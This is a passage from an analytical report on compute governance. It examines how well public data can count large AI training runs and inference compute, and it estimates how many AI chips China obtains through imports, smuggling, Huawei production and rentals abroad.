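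Developers have enough chips to train many models above 10^26 FLOP. If SpaceX's Colossus 2 is as large as Epoch AI estimates, the whole site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a day at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers. It would be surprising if nobody had released another model above that threshold since mid-2025. The lack of newer entries on the list therefore much more likely reflects missing data than an absence of new models.

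Missing estimates also affect the forecasts. In 2023, the database had 70 notable models with their own training runs, but compute estimates for only 44. Epoch AI argues that this makes little difference in the long run, because the number with estimates has grown faster than the total. It extrapolates that 61 of 88 models will have estimates in 2025 and 140 of 155 in 2030, raising the share from about 69% to 90%. That seems optimistic when the largest developers are disclosing less.

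Coverage is much worse for smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but only 84 of them both met its criteria for notable models and had specific compute estimates. A count based on those 84 would be too low by a factor of almost four. Counts at 10^25 FLOP will have the same problem as that much compute becomes common and more of the models trained with it attract little attention.

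Models that a developer never announces don't appear in the database. Epoch AI thinks the largest models are usually public, which is plausible because companies want to earn back what they spend on them. But a company could use a large model internally for months before releasing it, or use it only to generate training data for a smaller one. A regulator concerned with what developers can do inside their own data centers would miss these models if it relied on a public count.

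Other errors make the count too high. Epoch AI tries to count all versions of a model as one, but it lists GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately. It says that o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI built both on GPT-4o itself, the three entries should be one. A legal count could differ again because, as Kumar and Manning point out, a law may exclude models available only in other countries but include some modified versions of existing ones.

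Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, they expect that about 14 to 16 new models would qualify each year through 2028, instead of a number that keeps growing. This would be easier for a regulator to manage. But the regulator would have to know how much compute the largest run took, and an estimate three times too high would make the threshold three times too high.

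## Usage figures and surveys: how much compute goes into running models

A developer can add up the FLOP used in a training run once it ends, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. It runs in many data centers at once, for chatbots, search engines, office software and other companies' products, and the volume changes from hour to hour. Cloud companies run some of it on a developer's behalf, and anyone with enough chips can run an open model without telling its developer. Developers also use their own models, often without a sale or any public record.

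The compute used to run models is simpler to calculate than the compute used to train them. A model does about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, so an outsider needs only the number of tokens, the size of the models and the utilization of the chips. Companies publish some token counts but rarely say which models processed them. Wan and colleagues found that usage after release, training data and training compute are among the subjects developers disclose least about.

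### Token totals

Google has announced several token totals covering all its products. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives 980 trillion tokens a month in June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that fall. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Google was claiming 1.2 billion tokens a second by May 2026, or about 3.1 quadrillion a month.

Google gives a separate figure for customers who send requests directly to its models through an application programming interface (API). In early 2026, its *Q4 earnings call* put this at over 10 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. That is about 430 trillion a month, a third of the fall 2025 total and a seventh of the May 2026 total. Most of Google's tokens therefore seem to come from its own products, such as the summaries in its search results.

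The Decoder objects that Google's token totals mostly reflect computing effort and not how much people use the products. Computing effort is what compute governance researchers want to measure, but the effort per token varies between models. A model with 300 billion active parameters does 100 times as much calculation per token as one with 3 billion, and Google's total adds their tokens together. The total also very likely combines input and output tokens. If people send eight tokens for each one they get back, only about 130 million of the 1.2 billion tokens a second are output.

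Epoch AI says Google's token total has been growing around tenfold a year, but Google's announcements suggest slower growth. The Decoder's figures imply a little under 490 trillion tokens in May 2025, so the total grew about 6.5-fold over the following year. Much of that growth came from a doubling between the May and June 2025 announcements. From June 2025 to May 2026 the total grew 3.2-fold, an annual rate of less than fourfold. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve tokens grows 3.4-fold a year and concludes that demand is growing much faster. Google's recent figures only weakly support that conclusion, though Epoch AI also reports tenfold growth in the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers. That estimate is 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, about four times Google's traffic.

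### Samples of traffic and users

Routing services give a more detailed view of a much smaller amount of traffic. OpenRouter lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one interface, so its logs show which model handled each request and how many tokens went in and out. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah, Clark and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. The average input grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400.

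The whole OpenRouter sample is less than a tenth of what Google processed in one month of 2025, and it is not representative. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and large companies tend to have contracts with a developer or a cloud provider instead. OpenRouter's customers are more likely to be comparing models or looking for cheap ones. Over half of the tokens that open models processed there went to role-play, which can't be typical of business use.

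OpenRouter's data are still useful for comparing kinds of work. The Nvidia blog post *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites them for the claim that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. An agent works in many steps, and the text from each step becomes part of the input for the next.

Developers have better data and have published studies of them, mainly to show what people use AI for:

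- Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to sort messages from more than a million conversations. They report that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. The study covers consumer accounts, so it leaves out businesses and the API. It also leaves out users under 18 and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training.
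- Appel, McCrory, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, compared a million conversations in Anthropic's Claude app with a million API transcripts. In 77% of the API transcripts the customer had handed the whole task to Claude, compared with about half of the conversations in the app.
- Tomlinson, Jaffe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 conversations between Microsoft's Bing Copilot and people in the United States. The conversations date from 2024, before agents were common.

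Only the OpenAI study gives a total, and it is a count of messages. All three studies mostly report shares of conversations, which can be very different from shares of computing work. For example, if chats make up 90% of requests and the other 10% go to an agent that uses 15 times as many tokens per request, the agent accounts for over 60% of the tokens.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a newer source, Epoch AI's ChatGPT Usage explorer, which draws on metadata from 8.3 million messages. Stewart also reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Epoch AI also polls people about their AI use, with waves in March and July 2026. A poll can reach users of every company's products, including companies that publish no usage figures. But polls miss automated requests, and respondents don't know how many tokens they use, so someone who asks one question a day gives the same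 answer as someone who keeps ten agents running.

### Energy per prompt

In August 2025, Google published an estimate that the median text prompt in its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity (Elsworth, Huang, Patterson and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). The AI chips account for 0.14 watt-hours of this, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06, idle backup machines for 0.02, and cooling and other overheads for 0.02. Many earlier estimates by outsiders counted only the AI chips.

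Google's figure for the energy used by a median prompt was carefully measured, but it can't be used to calculate total energy use. Google didn't say how many prompts it handles, and the calculation would need the mean, which a small number of very long requests could push far above the median. The figure also excludes images and video, and it goes out of date quickly, since Google found that energy per prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in the previous year.

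For OpenAI, both numbers are available, though from different sources. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At 18 billion messages a week, that comes to an average of 36 megawatts (MW):

18 billion ÷ 168 hours × 0.34 watt-hours ≈ 36 MW

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity was 600 MW at the end of 2024 and 1,900 MW a year later, and that about half of its computing in 2025 went to inference. Even half of the lower figure is about eight times the 36 MW. Part of the gap must be API customers, business accounts and image generation, which the message count or the energy figure may leave out. Part is probably spare capacity for busy hours. Altman didn't explain what his average covers, so how much each contributes is unknown. Estimating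 OpenAI's inference capacity from prompts and energy alone would therefore have given a figure that was much too low.

### From tokens to chips

Token totals avoid some of these problems, because they can cover every product at once. The number of chips needed to process them is:

H100e = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × utilization)

Suppose a company processes 10^15 tokens (one quadrillion) in a 30-day month, or about 386 million a second. If its models have 10^11 active parameters on average, they do 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP each second. At 10% utilization, that takes about 390,000 H100e. Neither the average model size nor the utilization is public for any of the largest companies, and plausible values give very different answers:

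| Active parameters | 5% utilization | 10% utilization | 30% utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^10 | 234,000 H100e | 117,000 H100e | 39,000 H100e |
| 10^11 | 780,000 H100e | 390,000 H100e | 130,000 H100e |
| 3 × 10^11 | 2.3 million H100e | 1.2 million H100e | 390,000 H100e |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest, even though the number of tokens is exactly the same.

Utilization varies so much partly because operators choose between speed and volume. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes November test results for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, the same class of machine generated about 800 a second, or 161 for each user. Total output was 61 times higher under the heavier load, but one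 user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first word.

The formula also simplifies how models are run. It leaves out attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer, so it underestimates the compute needed for long requests. It counts every input token as new work, although operators often store and reuse the results for text that a model has already processed. It treats images and video as if they were text. It also uses a monthly average, although a company has to install enough chips for its busiest hour. Assuming low utilization can account for this extra capacity, but the utilization figure then depends partly on a guess about when customers use the service.

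The middle case gives 1.2 million H100e for Google's 3.1 quadrillion tokens a month, and the full range is 120,000 to 7.3 million. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the top of the range is very unlikely. The rest of the range is still too wide to show whether inference takes a small part of Google's computing capacity or most of it.

### What the chips could serve

Epoch AI has instead worked from chip supply, estimating how many tokens could be produced if every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. These chips number about 3.4 million and make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

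A rack of 72 of these chips processes a request's input tokens in parallel, so calculation speed limits that stage. Memory speed limits how fast the rack generates output, because at each step it must read the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters, which takes just under a millisecond. Each read can serve many users at once, but with inputs of 8,000 tokens, the benefit of adding users ends at about 870 per rack, when the chips reach their maximum calculation speed.

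Real systems fall short of this ideal. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of a closely related model and cut its estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. It then added up the output of all the racks for three request lengths. The last column here adds the input tokens the chips would process in the same time.

| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output per second |
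| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | 65 billion |

Longer inputs cut the output by a factor of 40 with the same chips and model. Agents tend to produce requests like those in the last row. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations also fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of the stored text to slower memory or disks.

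These figures give a rough check on the 10% utilization in the worked estimate. Kimi K2.6 has about 32 billion active parameters, so a full rack on short requests would reach about 64% of its 8-bit peak, partly because the model uses faster 4-bit numbers. On the longest requests, utilization across all the chips is about 24%. If servers are busy only 20% of the time, as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumes for inference in 2030, the averages fall to between 5% and 13%. That assumption is rough, so the check shows only that 10% is reasonable.

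Exponential View's world total is equivalent to about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI compares this with the output column and finds enough capacity for the first two kinds of request. But if the total includes input tokens, as Google's very likely does, the right comparison is with the last column, and there is more than enough capacity for all three. The world's reported tokens would then occupy 3% to 8% of these chips. Many models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and some of the chips were used for training, idle or not yet installed in a data center, but how much each of these factors matters can't be determined from token totals.

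Epoch AI estimates future demand by looking at heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it this heavily, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, which could exceed the supply for long requests. The upper figure is based on engineers always reaching Apple's spending limit, so it is better understood as a ceiling.

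### Who can run agents at scale

Li estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, an estimate that reflects newer chips' gains in memory and communication. Capacity to run agents could outgrow 8-bit computing capacity by even more. Koparkar reports that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300, though this is Nvidia's measurement of its own product.

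Li's figure describes what the chips sold could do if their owners used them for agents, and it doesn't depend on how many agents anyone ran that year. Owners may instead be using the chips to train models or select advertisements, or keeping them in a warehouse. Running agents also requires electricity, a capable model and enough work for the agents to do.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents could run on the chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They calculated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run. With the most capable current models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, 1.9 billion agents could run at once.

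Their own revenue comparison suggests that actual use could be far lower. If a fifth of this capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue is on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would pay for only 4% to 8% of the capacity. The same revenue would pay for more agents if prices fell, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. With a range that wide, revenue is a poor basis for estimating the number of agents.

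A government that wanted to know who could deploy a million agents would have to look at who controls the chips. The five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the central estimates in its AI Chip Users explorer, or about 30% of all the computing capacity sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* predicts that the top developers' share will rise, but for now most of the capacity is elsewhere, and some of its owners could run open models at very large scale.

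It isn't always clear who is running a model, either. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Microsoft's own service for OpenAI's models may use up to 25% as much computing capacity as OpenAI. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for them and may not have been able to move them to other work. It includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to Claude, about 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. Two developers with the same number of users could therefore have quite different totals because their contracts differ.

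### What export controls restrict

Export controls may limit how many people and agents a country can serve more than they limit the size of its largest training run. A month-long training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 49,000 H100e at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, or about 5% of the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Processing a quadrillion tokens a month would take 39% of those chips every month in the worked estimate's middle case.

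The argument's weak point is that final training runs are a small part of R&D. If Chinese developers need as many experiments as American ones, a shortage of chips will slow their research as well as their services. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to know how Chinese companies divide their chips between R&D and inference, but no public figure exists.

H100e leaves out memory, so it is also a poor guide to how many users China could serve with the H20. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, so a million H20s count as 150,000 H100e. But the H20 reads from memory about 20% faster than the H100. On tasks that depend mainly on memory speed, a million H20s could do as much work as 1.2 million H100s.

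### Developers' internal use

Published usage figures are least informative about developers' internal use of their own models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and Anthropic's prospectus suggests that serving customers took about a quarter of its compute spending in early 2026. Developers normally count their own researchers' use of a model as R&D, the same category as training runs, so outsiders can't separate the two.

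Some evidence suggests that internal use is growing very fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports this trend among the company's researchers, with their usage valued at the prices outside customers pay. At that rate, usage would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. The usage figures also can't be converted into a number of chips without knowing which models the researchers used and how much OpenAI's own costs differ from its prices. Meta's figure of 60 trillion tokens a month is easier to interpret, at about 2% of Google's total in May 2026, but it covers the whole company, not just its AI researchers.

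Even a small part of a developer's R&D compute could run a large number of agents. If half of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e goes to R&D, that is about 870,000 H100e. If OpenAI used a tenth of that to run a model like Kimi K2.6 on the longest requests, Epoch AI's throughput figures imply roughly 140,000 agents, each writing 35 tokens a second. The number would be lower for a larger model and much higher for shorter requests.

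A regulator concerned about AI systems speeding up AI research would want to know that number and which unreleased models the agents were using. Satellite images and electricity records would look much the same whether the chips were running those agents or serving customers. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could distinguish large-scale training from inference, but a company that identified inference would still need to find out whether the requests came from customers or the developer's own staff.

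## Customs records, court cases and informants: smuggled, domestic and rented chips in China

Chinese developers get their computing capacity from legally imported chips, smuggled chips, chips designed by Huawei and other Chinese companies, and chips rented in other countries. Legal imports are the best documented, because Nvidia designed special models for China and reported its revenue there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports before the April 2025 ban at almost $18 billion, equal to about 220,000 H100e. Legal sales have since collapsed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that in China "we have now dropped to zero". The other three sources therefore matter more now, but the evidence for them is much worse.

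### From a few smuggling cases to a total

Smugglers usually take chips out of the legal supply chain through a front company. Grunewald and Fist describe a case, reported by The Information, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, and rented data center space in Malaysia to hold the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Some weeks later, the chips went on to China.

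Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their evidence came from six news outlets, whose reporters interviewed brokers, and from their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged around 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be:

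57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

Only some sellers on one of the three sites gave this information, and some listings were probably fake. Grunewald and Fist therefore use the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists. Their estimate relies on a different calculation:

chips smuggled per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per year

The Wall Street Journal found about 70 vendors and reached 25 of them, so Grunewald and Fist allow for 38 to 150. They assume that each vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives about 118,000 chips a year. The full model gives a higher estimate, probably in part because it includes a 20% chance that smugglers also ran real cloud companies as fronts. Each company might have bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips and passed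 on 40% to 99% of them.

Sales per vendor are the weakest input. News reports suggested that vendors averaged about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the range Grunewald and Fist use. Their range extends higher because the same reports mentioned single orders of 2,000 chips or more. At 200 chips each, 75 vendors would have sold only 15,000, so most of the estimate comes from an assumption about large orders that reporters seldom see. Grunewald and Fist have also changed their view a lot. In a 2023 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), they guessed that smuggled chips in 2023 would number in the hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands.

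Epoch AI made two estimates of the compute smuggled into China through 2025. Its resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as Grunewald and Fist did, and gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Its diversion estimate starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, and gives 530,000. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

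The diversion estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, a total of 530,000 H100e implies that about 130,000 H100e of the known chips actually reached China. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million if the detection rate were 10%, or about 160,000 if it were 80%. Epoch AI gives the range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote.

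Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, also made an estimate, starting from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and projecting it into 2025. Epoch AI compares all three:

| Estimate | Years | Chips (90% interval) | H100e (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
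| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's chip count for the two years combined is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's. The gap in H100e is larger, at 47%, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence, since the two later ones both draw on Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI's interval is narrower than that of either of the two separate estimates it combines, partly because averaging two uncertain numbers narrows the spread. This narrowing would be fully justified only if the two estimates were independent, but several cases appear in both.

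### What the court cases establish

The cases in Epoch AI's list add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of the H100e. The larger is a US prosecution that began in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China. The manufacturer is widely believed to be Supermicro, which isn't a defendant.

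Epoch AI's list includes the whole $2.5 billion, equal to about 141,000 H100e. But the only shipments to China with a stated value in the indictment are $510 million of servers sent over a few weeks in spring 2025, or about 29,000 H100e at the same ratio. Prosecutors say elsewhere that "most" of the company's servers went to China, so Epoch AI's model assumes that between half and all of them did.

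The number of chips that courts have found to be in China is a minimum for the total smuggled, but it is still small. One plea deal covers 1,776 H100s. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Willy Sun, a broker in the $2.5 billion case, has pleaded guilty to four counts. Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. The larger figure of 282,000 H100e includes accusations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, so Epoch AI treats it as neither a minimum nor a maximum. Epoch AI still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher, because much smuggling goes undetected.

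The $2.5 billion case shows how smugglers avoid detection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an August 2025 audit that recorded 2,107 servers in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the auditors saw non-working dummies and the real servers were already in China. If each server held eight chips, the audit would have recorded about 17,000 chips in the wrong country. Before a US government inspection that December, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

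The US government also has few people to look for smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist count six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law limits what these officers can investigate inside China. Cases also take a long time to become public. Seven months passed between the August audit and the indictment, so any list of cases is least complete for the most recent period.

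More cases have appeared since Epoch AI published its estimate in April. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company's owner. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, and at that price $300 million would buy roughly 10,000 chips. Prosecutors in Taiwan say that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China. Those 74 servers would hold about 600 chips.

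Estimating the number of chips from their dollar value is also unreliable, because a chip's price depends on where in the supply chain it was sold. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of restricted chips reached China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI assumes this total reflects black-market prices and estimates about 24,000 chips. At the manufacturer's price, the same sum would buy about 32,000.

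### What customs records can and can't show

A smuggled chip may cross several borders, and customs offices often record it. But product codes match across countries only for the first six digits, which describe what a machine is for, not which chips it contains. Code 8471.50, for example, covers processing units for computers, so an ordinary web server and a server with eight H100s can both fall under it. If the total value under this code rises, a country may have bought AI servers, more ordinary servers, or the same servers at higher prices. Smugglers also give false descriptions. Grunewald and Fist mention shipments labeled as tea or toys, and prosecutors in Houston say that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a brand that didn't exist.

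The recorded destination is no more reliable. In the $2.5 billion case, many servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. US records would show exports to Taiwan. In a Los Angeles case, shipments left for Malaysia or Singapore with paperwork that looked valid, since exports to those countries didn't need a license at the time.

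Singapore shows how hard it is to interpret a trade surge. Grunewald and Fist point out that it accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, following a sharp rise that began shortly after the United States banned sales of the A800 and H800 to China. They argue that Southeast Asia had too few AI companies to need so many chips, and that a reasonable share was probably going to China.

Nvidia's annual report attributed 18% of revenue, more than $20 billion, to Singapore, but it assigned revenue by the customer's billing address and put actual shipments to Singapore at under 2% of revenue. Large companies often pay for chips through a Singapore office and install them elsewhere. Even if all 140,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's estimate had gone through Singapore at $28,000 each, they would have accounted for less than a fifth of the revenue attributed to it. The surge in that revenue was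 a good reason to investigate, and Singapore did arrest three people in a case involving $390 million of servers, but researchers couldn't tell from it how many chips went to China.

Comparing both countries' records of the same trade, as Juniewicz did for Malaysia and China, is more informative. Importers have less reason to lie to Chinese customs, since selling these chips isn't illegal in China. If the whole $3 billion gap between the two countries' records consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 170,000 H100e, a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. Some of the gap could be innocent, because import values usually include freight and insurance, and the two countries may treat goods that pass through Hong Kong differently.

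Records for a single company can be even better. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing GPUs are the second-largest case in Epoch AI's list. But they could be in storage, in transit or at another site, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

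### How many Ascends Huawei makes

The highest estimate of Huawei's Ascend production in 2025 is four times the lowest. Epoch AI compared estimates from the US Commerce Department, the investment firm Bernstein and SemiAnalysis before choosing its own figures. The last column converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) using Epoch AI's rates, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
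| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 | 70,000–153,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 555,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Bernstein's chip total is 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but its computing capacity is about 30% lower because it assumes fewer of the stronger chips. Bernstein's figures fall outside Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025, which is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval looks too narrow, given that a serious analyst disagrees by this much.

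Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Each finished 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the logic circuits. Huawei then links finished chips into working systems, such as its CloudMatrix, which has 384. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the SemiAnalysis report behind the 805,000 figure, say that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. If 75% of packaging attempts succeed, as Grunewald and Fist assume, those dies would make:

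2.9 million ÷ 2 × 0.75 ≈ 1.1 million 910Cs

Patel and colleagues call the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, both numbers could be right, because the department's would measure what China could make without foreign parts and SemiAnalysis's would measure how many Ascends Huawei had. Much of Huawei's "domestic" production would then depend on dies and memory it had stockpiled or smuggled.

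Dies also need memory to become finished chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had acquired 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and that Huawei would run short by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from a blank wafer to a finished chip, so most dies started in the second half of one year become chips in the next.

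Confusing dies with chips can change a forecast by a factor of two. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), a Bloomberg report published by Gulf News, put Huawei's planned 2026 output at up to 1.6 million dies. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Each of those chips has two dies, so Epoch AI's estimate requires about 3 million dies, nearly twice the planned maximum.

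Epoch AI built its 2026 figure from Huawei's sources of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung memory, plus memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues had predicted that Chinese memory would support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. The two forecasts nearly agree on that point and differ mostly over the 950PR, which avoids the shortage by using slower memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI took the figure of 750,000 from a press report on Huawei's plans, so half of its estimate depends on Huawei meeting a target.

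Huawei has said little that would settle how many Ascend chips it makes. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported in September that the company admitted it couldn't keep up with demand. *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026) reports a claim by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. Nvidia's legal sales there are near zero, so the claim could be true at almost any level of Ascend production.

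Huawei's expected revenue offers a rough check on the estimate of 1.5 million chips. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which would be $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. Either the 950PR is much cheaper, Huawei leaves the chips it uses itself out of its revenue, or the estimate is too high.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

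Rented chips are the least documented of the four sources. Until recently, a Chinese company could generally rent Nvidia's best chips in a foreign data center without breaking US rules, so there were no smuggling cases to count. Cloud companies' contracts with customers are rarely public, and their accounts don't usually name the customers.

The ownership data already credit these chips to the landlord, so simply adding them to China's total would count them twice.

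The nationality of a chip's owner isn't always clear. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

Prospectuses provide limited data on rented chips. MiniMax and Z.ai together disclosed $357 million of R&D compute spending over a year. At Denain and Wu's price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that would rent about 14,000 to 27,000 H800s around the clock, so these two developers could have been renting at most that many abroad for research. China's largest technology companies could rent far more, but they don't publish a comparable figure.

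If the 86,000 Megaspeed GPUs that inspectors found were the same mix of models as the missing ones, they would equal about 190,000 H100e. If Chinese customers had rented all of them, this one company would have made China's usable capacity nearly a fifth higher than the estimate from ownership data. There is no public record of how much they actually rented.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent out "significant volumes" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is in one of those places.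 The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, too recently to have produced any public evidence about the size of the rental market.

### A range for the total

Most of these estimates can be added up for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures, China had by then legally imported or produced chips equivalent to roughly 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e. Huawei accounts for about 710,000 of that, which leaves 300,000 to 500,000 for legal imports. Cambricon adds about 35,000.

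| Source | Low (H100e) | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Huawei and Cambricon | 600,000 | 750,000 | 900,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Total in China | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |
| Rented abroad | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

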